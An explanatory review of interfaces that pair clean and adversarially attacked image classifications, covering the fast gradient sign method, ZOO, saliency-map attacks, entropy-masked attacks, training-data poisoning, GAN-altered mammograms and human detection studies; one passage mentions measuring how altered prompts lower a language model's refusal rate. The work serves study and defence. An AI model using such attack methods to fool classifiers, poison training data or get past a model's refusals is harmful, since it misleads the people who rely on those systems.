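# Interfaces that compare clean and adversarial predictions: do they help people catch manipulated outputs?

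## Clean predictions, adversarial predictions and the shift in confidence between them

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture, usually with a probability for the label. Small, deliberate changes to the picture can make the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers have built interfaces that show the predictions for the original and altered pictures side by side, each with its probability. Some of these interfaces are for teaching, and others are for testing models.

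Comparing a model's clean and adversarial predictions could make people harder to fool in three ways. The comparison may teach them how attacks work, help them catch an attack, or change how much they rely on the model. An experiment that measures only one of these effects does not show whether the others occur.

### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

The attacker starts from an input that the classifier gets right, the clean input x, and looks for a nearby input x′ that it gets wrong. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, write the condition for success as

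g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here g(x) is the classifier's label for x, Δ measures the distance between two inputs, and ε, the perturbation size, is the largest distance the attacker may move the input. An x′ that meets both conditions is an adversarial example. This attack is untargeted because any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label t, so the first condition becomes g(x′) = t. Norton and Qi (2017), in *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, look for the smallest change that succeeds, whereas Xu and colleagues accept any successful change within a fixed limit.

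The distance limit ε can be interpreted only if the measure of distance is known. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ distance) is 0.01, the Euclidean length of the change (L2) is 1, and the number of pixels changed (L0) is 10,000. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the L2 distance is still 1, but the L∞ distance and the L0 count are also 1. A person might well spot the white dot and miss the faint shift across the whole picture. The distance limit is a proxy for what people can see, and only an experiment with people can show whether they miss a given change.

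Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for finding such inputs, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that developers minimise when they train the model. It falls as the model gives the correct label y a higher probability. θ stands for the model's trained weights. The attack leaves these unchanged and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so a gradient of (0.8, −0.002, 0.3) over three pixels becomes (+1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.01, the attacker then brightens the first and third pixels by 0.01 and darkens the second by the same amount.

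Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the way they add up across many pixels. In a linear model, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight raises that score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 10,000 pixels, the score rises by 10. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its effects tend to cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a picture from "panda" to "gibbon" with an ε of 0.007, which is the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

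As an alternative to the linear account, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), mentions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that models may rely on features of the data that do not line up with human perception. For a display, which explanation is right matters less than the trade-off in ε. A larger value makes a wrong label more likely but also makes the change easier for a human to see, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit.

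The fast gradient sign method also needs access to the model's internals, because an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly without the weights. NIST calls this the white-box setting and says that the main reason for analysing it is to test systems against a worst-case adversary. Attackers who can only send queries have other methods, some of which succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images. A display built around the gradient method therefore shows an attack that testers would run, which may differ from the attacks users encounter.

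### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer yields one raw score per label, and a function named softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula: for scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

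The model predicts the label with the largest p_k, and that value is its confidence. Because the scores are exponentiated, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between them. A label that scores three points above another is about 20 times as probable, and adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a model chooses between cat, dog and rabbit. On a clean photograph of a cat, its scores are (4, 2, 1). After an attack on the photograph, the scores are (2.5, 5, 1).

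| Label | Clean score | Clean probability | Attacked score | Attacked probability | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 0.07 | −0.77 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.91 | +0.79 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The model was 84% confident when it was right and is 91% confident now that it is wrong. A person who sees only the second result has a high number attached to a plausible label, and the number gives no hint of trouble. (The rabbit score did not move at all. Its probability fell because the dog took a larger share of the total.)

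The last column is the confidence shift, the difference between the model's class probabilities on the two versions of the input. Adding the absolute values (0.77 + 0.79 + 0.03) gives a single figure of about 1.59, the L1 distance between the two outputs. Xu and colleagues chose this distance as a natural measure for comparing predictions, but noted that others, such as Euclidean distance, would also work. It ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when all the probability moves from one label to another, so 1.59 is a very large shift. Yet the model's highest class probability rose only from 0.84 to 0.91. A display that showed these two confidences without the labels would make the attack look like a minor improvement.

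Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.25, to attack networks that classify handwritten digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those mistakes. They then trained a network of the same kind on both clean and attacked images, and the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. The new network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so they would look nearly as convincing to a user.

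Attacks do not always raise a model's confidence. Xu and colleagues tested a small image classifier designed for phones, whose confidence on clean images averaged 75.48%. On attacked images, the average was 99.71% when they applied the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in small steps, and 63.99% when they applied it in a single step. The differences from the clean average are only rough, because the attacked images came from a separate set of 100 pictures that the model had classified correctly. The researchers had also tuned the attacks towards high confidence, because they reasoned that a defender could easily reject unconfident results. A rule such as "distrust anything below 70%" would therefore catch only attackers who had not planned for it.

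### Why calibration does not remove the problem

One might argue that the fault lies in poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a calibrated model would be less confident when attacked. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it gets 80 right out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8. Guo and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If 60 predictions average 0.9 in confidence and 48 of them are correct, the gap is 0.1. If the other 40 average 0.6 and 24 are correct, the gap is zero. The error is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

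In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of that time were overconfident, unlike the smaller networks of a decade or more earlier. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer network families were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

But good calibration on ordinary images doesn't guarantee good calibration on attacked ones. Calibration is averaged over a population of inputs, and Guo and colleagues assume that the inputs used to adjust a model and those used to test it come from the same population. An attacker picks inputs because the model fails on them. Temperature scaling, the fix Guo and colleagues favour, divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, confidence in the clean "cat" above drops from 0.84 to 0.63 and confidence in the attacked "dog" from 0.91 to 0.70, so the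 wrong answer still has the higher confidence. The L1 shift falls from 1.59 to about 0.94, although the attack and both labels are the same as before. The size of a displayed shift therefore depends partly on how the developers scaled the scores.

### Who has the clean original

Calculating the 1.59 in the example required both the clean and the attacked input. A paired display shows both, with the model's output on each. Norton and Qi's 2017 web tool is an early example. It shows the original digit and the attacked digit side by side, with a bar chart of label probabilities under each. A single-input display shows only the input that arrived and the model's output on it, as in ordinary use of a classifier.

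A paired display requires the clean original, which only some users have. Students have it when a teaching tool generates the attack from a stored image. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) describes one such tool, AdvEx, for newcomers to the subject. Testers have the original because they made the attack themselves. An auditor may have it if the developer hands over the test set together with its attacked versions. A bank clerk looking at an uploaded identity photograph, or a moderator looking at a video, has only the one file, and would hardly need it if a trustworthy original were available.

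Experiments with a paired display are limited in what they can show, because someone who sees two panels, one of them marked as attacked, has nothing left to detect. That person may learn a great deal and may later do better with a single input, but only a test with a single input can establish whether they do. Some methods estimate a confidence shift without the original. Feature squeezing, for example, compares the model's output on an input with its output on a simplified copy. However, the software has to produce that comparison, and the user then has to judge the result.

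### Learning, detection, trust and reliance

Learning about attacks is the easiest of the possible effects to test, with questions on how an attack works or what a larger ε does. Detection means judging whether a particular input, model or output was manipulated. Trust and reliance are separate effects, though researchers have often conflated them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude, which a questionnaire can record, and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting the advice. The two don't always match. A person may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having checked any of its advice, and another may distrust a system but still have to use it.

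Relying on a model more is not necessarily better. People over-rely on it when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Under the definition the review adopts, appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. If a model is right on 70 of 100 cases, a user who accepts every answer accepts 30 wrong ones. If the user then sees a demonstration of an attack and starts rejecting half of the answers at random, they will accept only 15 wrong answers on average, but they will also reject 35 correct ones. A questionnaire would record the user's loss of trust but could not show that their new caution was indiscriminate.

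In their review, Raees and Papangelis coded the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six, which gives some reason to keep expectations low. The interventions were general decision-making aids rather than displays of attacks, and 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices.

With images, people can also rely on a model appropriately without detecting manipulation. A person who sees a panda labeled "gibbon" will rightly overrule the model without suspecting that somebody tampered with the file. When users cannot judge the answer themselves, as with a scan that only a specialist can read, noticing the manipulation may be their only protection.

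Measuring detection requires both the hit rate (H), the share of manipulated items that a person flags as manipulated, and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of clean items that the same person flags. Either rate alone can mislead, because people can raise their hit rate just by flagging more items overall. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion for flagging an item. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes an observer who receives noisy evidence and says "yes" once it passes some criterion. The observer can move the criterion at will, while sensitivity depends on how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of item lies. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

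Take 100 attacked and 100 clean images, and three outcomes.

| | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any display | 50 | 10 | 1.28 |
| After a display that breeds general suspicion | 80 | 33 | 1.28 |
| After a display that improves discrimination | 80 | 10 | 2.12 |

Hits alone would show the same gain, from 50 to 80, for both displays, but the suspicious group has only become more willing to say "attacked". The criterion, −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures this willingness, with lower values meaning that a person flags more readily. In the suspicious group it drops from 0.64 to −0.20. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* uses the same formula to separate cautious responders from liberal ones. Some studies score responses in the opposite direction. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related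 misinformation*, a hit is a true item that a person correctly accepts as true, so a false alarm means believing a falsehood.

General suspicion does more harm when attacks are rare. A set like the phishing detector's has 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples. If the other 4,500 are clean, then at the invented rates above, a reviewer flags 50 attacks and 450 clean samples before seeing the display, so one flag in ten is correct. After seeing the display that breeds suspicion, the reviewer flags 80 attacks and 1,485 clean samples, so about one in twenty is correct.

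## AdvEx and other tools that show an attack beside its clean original

Researchers have built displays that pair clean and adversarial inputs for students new to adversarial examples and for specialists who study them. How much either group learns may depend on what else the display shows.

### A digit, an attack and two bar charts

Adversarial-Playground, a 2017 web tool by Norton and Qi, lets the user pick an attack from a menu, set its strength with a slider and choose a handwritten digit. The tool shows the digit above a bar chart of the likelihood that the classifier gives each label from 0 to 9. For a targeted attack, the user also picks the wrong label that the attack should produce, such as 5 for a picture of a 6. A few seconds after the user clicks, the attacked digit appears beside the original with its own bar chart, so the user can see which label gained the probability that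 the correct one lost.

How the attacked digit looks depends on the attack. The fast gradient sign method makes a small change across the whole picture. The Jacobian saliency map approach, also on the menu, limits how many pixels can change, so it alters a few heavily and leaves most of the picture alone. In each round, it finds the pair of pixels whose change would most raise the target label's likelihood and lower that of the other labels, and alters both. It stops when the classifier returns the target label or the number of altered pixels reaches the limit.

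A digit of 28 by 28 pixels contains about 307,000 possible pairs, and checking them all in every round is slow for a live demonstration. Norton and Qi therefore required one pixel of each pair to come from a shortlist of influential pixels. With 15% of the pixels on the shortlist and at most 15% of pixels altered, the average time per image fell from 0.745 to 0.473 seconds, while the success rate hardly changed (82.4% against 81.6%). This saves about a third of the time, less than the doubling of speed they claim in their abstract. They also cut the user's total wait from 4.8 to 3.3 seconds by drawing the images in the browser instead of on the server. None of these tests measured what learners understand from the two charts.

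You et al., who later built AdvEx, doubt that digits are a good choice. Changes to a black-and-white digit are easy to see, and they worry that learners will get a "false sense of security" about their ability to tell attacked images from clean ones. With photographs, the two versions can look identical, and then placing them side by side explains very little. A teacher they interviewed similarly said that the comparison leaves it unclear why the model goes wrong.

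The worry about false security is plausible, but You and colleagues did not test it. Researchers could test it by asking learners how many attacked images they expect to spot, then showing them single images and counting how many they spot.

### AdvEx, from the slider to the confidence bars

Before designing AdvEx, You and colleagues interviewed three people who had studied adversarial attacks and three who taught the subject. They drew five goals from the interviews and earlier research. The tool should show what an attack does to a whole dataset as well as to one image, and it should work with different attacks and classifiers. Users should be able to compare models, change the perturbation size and see the result, and follow the attack step by step.

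The demonstration version uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. It shows two classifiers side by side, for instance one with ordinary training and one trained to resist attacks. To run the fast gradient sign method, the user sets ε to 0, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 with a slider and presses the attack button. The largest value corresponds to about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

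On the left of the screen, each classifier has two accuracy bars, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and the second bar now drops. Each classifier also has a scatterplot in which each circle represents an image. Just before its final layer, the network represents an image as a long list of numbers, which software compresses into two coordinates to position the circle. Images that the network represents similarly therefore tend to lie close together. The left half of each circle shows the colour of the true label, and the right half shows the colour of the current prediction. A correctly classified airplane is entirely red. If the attack makes the classifier return "automobile", the right half turns orange, and the circle may move elsewhere in the plot.

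Clicking on a circle shows the original image, the added noise and the attacked image, which the user can enlarge and compare. A bar chart shows the confidence for each of the ten classes before and after the attack, side by side. Hovering over a pair of bars shows the exact difference.

The accuracy bars and scatterplots give context that a single pair lacks. One airplane's changed label could be a rare error or typical of nearly every airplane in the set, and the paired bars look the same in both cases. The scatterplots need careful reading because two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances in a much longer list of numbers. At least one of the available methods, t-SNE, also gives a different layout on each run, so You et al. average several runs to reduce this effect.

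The colours can also mislead. A circle with two colours at ε = 0.02 may be an image that the classifier got wrong before the attack, and a learner could easily blame the attack for the error. One expert who tried AdvEx suggested showing the original prediction as well as the current one.

AdvEx can also run ZOO (short for zeroth order optimization), an attack that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It searches for an image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

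‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the clean image x. The function f measures how far the attack is from success, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing part of the input very slightly, querying the model and measuring how much the output changes.

An expert who had used both attacks said the confidence view lets learners see that ZOO "pushes instances just past the decision boundary", the point at which the model's label changes. The formula gives a likely reason. If f stops falling once the label has flipped, any further change to the image only adds distance. The fast gradient sign method uses its full allowance of ε even when a smaller change would flip the label. In an invented example, the model might score a cat photograph attacked with ZOO at 0.47 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and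 the paired bars would show a learner that the wrong label won only narrowly.

### What the AdvEx study measured

A study of AdvEx by You and colleagues had 12 participants, recruited at a local university, who knew some machine learning but little or nothing about adversarial attacks. They first took a quiz with four questions on basic machine learning and five on material that AdvEx teaches. They then had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore the fast gradient sign method in AdvEx, knowing that another quiz would follow. The second quiz repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones on the taught material.

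The researchers excluded two of the 12 participants, who had scored below 50% on the basic questions. The other ten spent an average of 16 minutes with AdvEx, and their mean score on taught questions rose from 50% to 93.33%. Even in so small a group, this gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00011), and it was nearly as large with all 12 participants included (51.67% to 90%). Scores on the basic questions stayed about the same (85% before and 82.5% after), which suggests that the participants had not simply become better at taking quizzes.

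However, the two headline percentages come from different tests. The first covers five questions and the second fifteen, ten of them new, so the gain depends partly on how hard the new questions were. The improvement was also significant on the nine repeated questions alone, but participants had already seen those questions and knew what to look for. They also took the second quiz straight after using the tool, so the scores don't measure what they would remember a week later.

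A more serious gap is that no participants learned the same material without AdvEx. You and colleagues say they did not compare it with another tool because Adversarial-Playground offers only a fraction of what one part of AdvEx does, and Bluff, which displays neurons inside a network, has a different purpose. They did not compare it with ordinary teaching because they intend AdvEx to supplement it.

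The first of these reasons is weak, because a comparison with a simpler tool is needed to find out whether the extra views help. If learners did equally well with two pictures and two bar charts, the scatterplots and the second classifier would add little for beginners. The tutorial also explained in words what an adversarial attack is, and AdvEx contains further text, so a few pages of text alone might have produced much of the same gain. The study is good evidence that novices learn from a session with AdvEx, but it doesn't show how much of that learning comes from seeing clean and attacked predictions together.

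The participants also never had to judge whether somebody had altered an image shown on its own, and the quizzes did not measure whether they trusted a classifier less or overruled it more often.

You and colleagues also interviewed seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, after each had explored both attacks on four classifiers. All seven thought AdvEx would benefit learners, but two had already taken part in the interviews behind the design goals, so they were judging a tool they had helped to shape. The experts' specific comments are probably more informative than their general approval. One noted that the model comparison can show that deeper networks are not necessarily more robust to attack.

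### Tracing the difference inside the network

Paired confidence bars show that probability moved from one label to another, but not why. Some tools for specialists therefore follow the clean and attacked images through the network's layers. In these tools, a neuron is a unit that responds to a visual feature, such as an edge in an early layer or an animal's face in a late one.

*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) maps the neurons that respond most strongly to clean and attacked images. AEVis looks for the layers where the network's responses to the two images diverge. It first appeared in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended it in a paper with the same title. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks the neurons in one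 late layer by how much an attack affects them.

| Source | What the user compares | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Neurons active for clean images of two classes and for attacked images | Worked examples by the developers |
| Cao and colleagues | Critical neurons for an attacked image, its original and a clean image of the wrong class | Test of the extraction method; case study with one expert |
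| Li and colleagues | Image pairs with probabilities, and the image regions to which each neuron responds | Case studies; sessions with two experts |

For a pair of labels such as panda and armadillo, Bluff compares three groups of images: clean pandas, clean armadillos, and attacked pandas that the classifier labels as armadillos. The attack is projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps and keeps the total change within ε. For each group, Bluff finds the neurons in every layer with the strongest typical response and colours them by role. Green neurons matter only for the original class, blue only for the target class, orange for both, and red only for the attacked images. Adding clean armadillos to the usual pair of clean and attacked images is useful because the user can check whether an attacked panda activates the same neurons as a real armadillo.

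An attack sometimes excites other neurons. When the attack made the classifier mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes, Das and colleagues found that it had activated neurons that respond to blue, although vine snakes are green. They then compared a weak attack (ε = 0.1) with a strong one (ε = 0.5). On the snakes, the weak attack used 28 red neurons and the strong one only 9. The numbers were 29 and 8 for pandas and armadillos, and 42 and 16 for ambulances that the classifier took for street signs. They concluded that weak attacks combine many unrelated features.

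If that is right, two attacks can produce similar confidence bars in quite different ways. But the evidence comes from three pairs of classes, and the counts depend on where Bluff cuts off its list of important neurons. A strong attack may excite the target class's neurons so much that fewer red ones appear on the list. Das and colleagues mention positive early feedback from researchers and students but leave user studies for later.

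AEVis traces each image's "datapath", the smallest set of neurons and connections that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. It draws three datapaths as streams running through the layers: one for the attacked image, one for its clean original and one for a clean image of the wrong class. The attacked image's stream starts close to the original's, then moves away and joins the third. Users can open the layer where the streams separate and look for neurons that responded to the original but not to the attacked version.

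In the main case study, an expert examined an image of a panda that the classifier had labelled a guenon monkey. He found neurons that responded to the dark outline of the panda's ear in the clean image but not in the attacked one. Other neurons responded to something like a monkey's eye in the top right corner, which later layers combined with nearby markings into a face. The account is detailed and quite convincing, but it is one expert's interpretation of the displays. A direct test would be to restore the response to the ear and see whether the label "panda" came back. The expert had helped set the requirements for AEVis, and his team had developed the attack.

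Cao and colleagues checked more systematically how often the streams behave this way. They looked for cases where the attacked image moved steadily towards the wrong class over the last eight layers. Across 100 classes, their method found this pattern in about 4% of comparisons between an attacked image and the most similar clean image of the wrong class, while an earlier method found it in about 1%. This is an improvement by their measure, but the measure assumes that the pattern exists, because nobody knows the true datapaths. The low rate may reflect the strict criterion, but it still gives little reason to treat the panda as typical.

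Li and colleagues' system is the closest to an ordinary paired display. It shows a grid of paired clean and attacked images, with a bar above each image showing the probability of its predicted label. Users can sort the pairs by perturbation size or by the probabilities. Sorting by size brings up the attacks that are hardest to see, including very small changes that make the classifier label cats "dog" with almost 100% confidence.

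For a chosen pair, the system also finds the regions through which the attack works. It copies the attacked image into the clean one, one small patch at a time, and reruns the classifier to record how each patch alone changes the probability. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for the clean image and an attacked patch over the face lowers it to 0.70, the face gets a high value on a map of these changes. An expert pointed out that an attack may depend on several regions together. Each patch could then look harmless when tested alone, even though the full set changes the label.

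Li and colleagues use the system to explain why the classifier mistook a plane for a car. One neuron responded to wheels in clean pictures of planes, and another to wheels in clean pictures of cars. After the attack on the plane, the first neuron stopped responding and the second responded to the plane's wheels. Two researchers who had not worked on the system were then each guided through prepared cases like this one for about 90 minutes. Both gave mostly positive feedback, and one thought of retraining the classifier with the wheels masked, so that it would have to learn other features of a car. This suggests that the display can give specialists ideas, but the guided sessions don't show whether the researchers would have found the neurons on their own.

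Both Bluff and the system of Li and colleagues leave out failed attacks. On a large collection of photographs of places, a little over 60% of Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded, so more than a third of the attacked images were not shown. Leaving them out makes sense for someone studying how successful attacks work. But someone using the display to decide how far to rely on the classifier would see a failure in every pair and could easily conclude that it has no resistance to attacks. The accuracy bars in AdvEx are a simple protection against that mistake.

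### When the attacker changes the training data

All of these tools keep the model fixed and compare two versions of an input. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) covers data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the trained model makes a particular mistake. Here the user instead compares the predictions of the original and poisoned models on the same input.

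For each input, the display draws a vertical line to represent the decision boundary, with one class on each side. One circle marks the original model's prediction, another marks the poisoned model's, and an arrow connects them. The length of a small line in each circle shows the probability. The distance from a circle to the boundary shows how much the input would have to change before the model switched labels. The software estimates this by moving the input step by step in many random directions and counting the steps until the label flips. A prediction can therefore cross the boundary but remain so close to it that another small change to the input could reverse the label.

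In one case study, Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 200 images each of the digits 6 and 8. They selected the image of an 8 that needed the most poisoned training examples before the model classified it as a 6. Even this image needed only roughly 14, or 3.5% of the training data. The chart comparing the clean and poisoned models showed almost no difference in overall performance, and no other image's label changed. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack, but the arrow for that image makes it obvious.

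But drawing the arrow requires the original model. Ma and colleagues have it because they do the poisoning themselves, and they intend the tool for exploring weaknesses in advance. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger has no original to compare it with.

### Extending the comparison to text

The classifiers in these tools all date from before 2025, and nearly all label images. You et al. expect AdvEx's accuracy bars, scatterplots and confidence bars to work for text classifiers too, with a view that highlights the altered letters replacing the image comparison. Cao et al. suggest that AEVis, which illustrates a neuron with parts of images, could similarly use the words to which the neuron responds most.

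For text, the slider would have to set something like the number of letters or words replaced, because an attacker can't change a letter by 0.01 the way they can brighten a pixel. Readers can, at least in principle, see every replacement, so side-by-side comparison would be more informative for text than for photographs that look identical. However, a changed word may not look suspicious to someone who has only the altered version.

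Language models that write free text are also hard to chart because they have no short list of labels to put under the bars. They assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text, one position at a time, so a chart for a single position shows little about the whole reply. One alternative is to run the clean and altered prompts many times each and count the kinds of reply. If a model refused a harmful request in 19 of 20 runs and an altered version of it in 6 of 20, a display could show the fall from 95% to 30% much as AdvEx shows a fall in confidence. Because these percentages would be estimates from a sample, a drop from 19 refusals to 17 could easily be chance, though a drop to 6 would be clear.

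## What people detect by eye in altered photographs and medical scans

A display meant to help people catch attacks should let them catch more than they would on their own. Researchers have measured how well people detect altered photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays without such a display. In most of the experiments, people looked at one image at a time and judged whether it was genuine, without seeing a model's prediction.

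### Bird photographs at four perturbation sizes

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) mainly proposes a way to train classifiers, but it also includes a survey of 330 people on how they perceive attacks at a given ε. Each person judged 50 images, which were ten bird photographs in five versions each, the clean original and copies attacked with an ε of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The smallest attack could change each colour value by at most one brightness step. Before starting, participants saw a clean photograph next to a heavily attacked one, and another clean photograph next to a barely attacked one.

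Participants almost always missed the attack at 1/255. They caught it more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka also chart how often people flagged the clean photographs, but they discuss only how often people caught the altered ones. The false-alarm rate was probably low, because people who often flagged clean photographs would also have flagged many of the 1/255 copies, which look almost the same.

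The attack that people missed, at 1/255, cut a standard network's accuracy on bird photographs from 73.72% to 0.15%. Redgrave and Czajka then trained a network of the same design to resist attacks. It scored 42.65% at 1/255 and 5.04% at 8/255, but its accuracy on clean photographs was 52.28%, about 21 points lower than the standard network's. Robust training and human inspection could therefore complement each other, since the training helps most against small changes and people notice large ones.

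Ordinary users would probably catch fewer attacks than these participants did. Four in five of the images contained an attack, and participants had nothing else to look for. Each bird also appeared five times, so anyone who remembered a cleaner copy could compare the two.

The survey gives some support to the worry that teaching tools create a false sense of security. The top setting of AdvEx's slider is close to 8/255, where most people could see the change. A learner who practises mainly at that setting may expect to notice attacks in general. (AdvEx uses much smaller images, so the exact rates may not carry over.)

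### Hiding the change in busy parts of a picture

The visibility of an attack also depends on where in the picture the changes fall. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, compared two attacks that both made a classifier return a chosen wrong label with 99% confidence. The first repeats small gradient steps over the whole picture, which can leave visible patterns in plain areas. The second takes the same steps only where the picture is already complex. It measures complexity around each pixel by the entropy of the grey levels nearby:

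S = −Σ p log p

p is the share of neighbouring pixels that have a particular grey level. In a patch of uniform grey, one level has a share of 1, so the entropy S is 0. In a patch with eight equally common levels, S is 3 if the logarithm has base 2. The attack doesn't change pixels with low entropy. Because it changes fewer pixels, it may have to change each one more, so the better-hidden attack can have the larger L∞ distance.

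Göpfert and colleagues showed 35 people pairs of pictures for five seconds each. One picture was always the clean original, and the other was an identical copy, a version altered by a standard attack, or a version altered by a hidden attack. When the pictures were the same, participants almost always said so. They called the pictures "identical" much more often with the hidden attack than with the standard one. So people can miss a change even in a paired display, with the clean original beside the altered picture. They might do better with more time or a way to enlarge the pictures.

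These experiments differ in so many ways that their detection rates are hard to compare. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard procedure, SCOOTER, for attacks with no ε limit, such as recolouring the furniture in a photograph. Participants take a colour-vision test and then have to pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass then rate 50 clean and 50 attacked images, one at a time, on a slider from −100 (certain the image is unmodified) to +100 (certain it is modified).

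The 2024 paper is a design proposal, with a plan to recruit 690 people for each of three attacks. With as many clean images as attacked ones, researchers can estimate false alarms as precisely as hits. The slider lets them choose afterwards whether to count every rating above 0 as a flag, or only those above 50, so they could compare two attacks at the same false-alarm rate. But the test with pairs screens out many people who cannot see the changes, so the results would describe people who are better than average at seeing them.

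### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

People can overrule an obviously wrong label even if they miss the attack. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, studied an attack that makes the wrong label look plausible. They used software to insert signs of cancer into normal mammograms and erase them from mammograms of patients with cancer. A radiologist who trusts the altered image could then make the same mistake as the diagnostic model.

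The software was a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a mammogram y into an altered version y′, and the discriminator D scores how well y′ passes for a real image of the opposite diagnosis. The generator learns to make this quantity small:

‖y′ − y‖² / ‖y‖² − D(y′)

The first term penalises changes to the original, and the second rewards a convincing result. There is no fixed limit (ε) on the size of the changes. The discriminator began as a copy of the diagnostic model, so the attack used knowledge of the model it targeted.

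The diagnostic model classified 363 of 438 real test images correctly, but altering these 363 images changed its classification in 251 cases (69.1%). Erasing cancer worked in 42 of 44 images, and inserting it worked in 209 of 319. Erasing may have worked more often because the model already tended to classify images as negative. It had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers before any attack.

Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then judged single images as real, not real or unsure. They didn't make a diagnosis or see the model's output. After two introductory sessions with only real images, they judged 436 images, about half of them altered. They then trained on 100 examples, each showing side by side a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two. Nobody explained what to look for. After this training, they judged 440 new images, again about half of them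 altered.

The training session resembled a paired display without the predictions. Comparing the sessions before and after it therefore tests whether studying such pairs helps people catch an attack when they later see only one image.

| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images caught, before and after | Real images not accepted as real, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
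| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% | 1.0, 0.5 |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 0%, 3% | 2.2, 1.9 |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% | 2.1, 2.2 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% | 0.1, −0.2 |

The d′ values are approximate. They are calculated from the rounded rates, with "unsure" responses to real images counted as false alarms and one false alarm assumed for Reader 3 before training.

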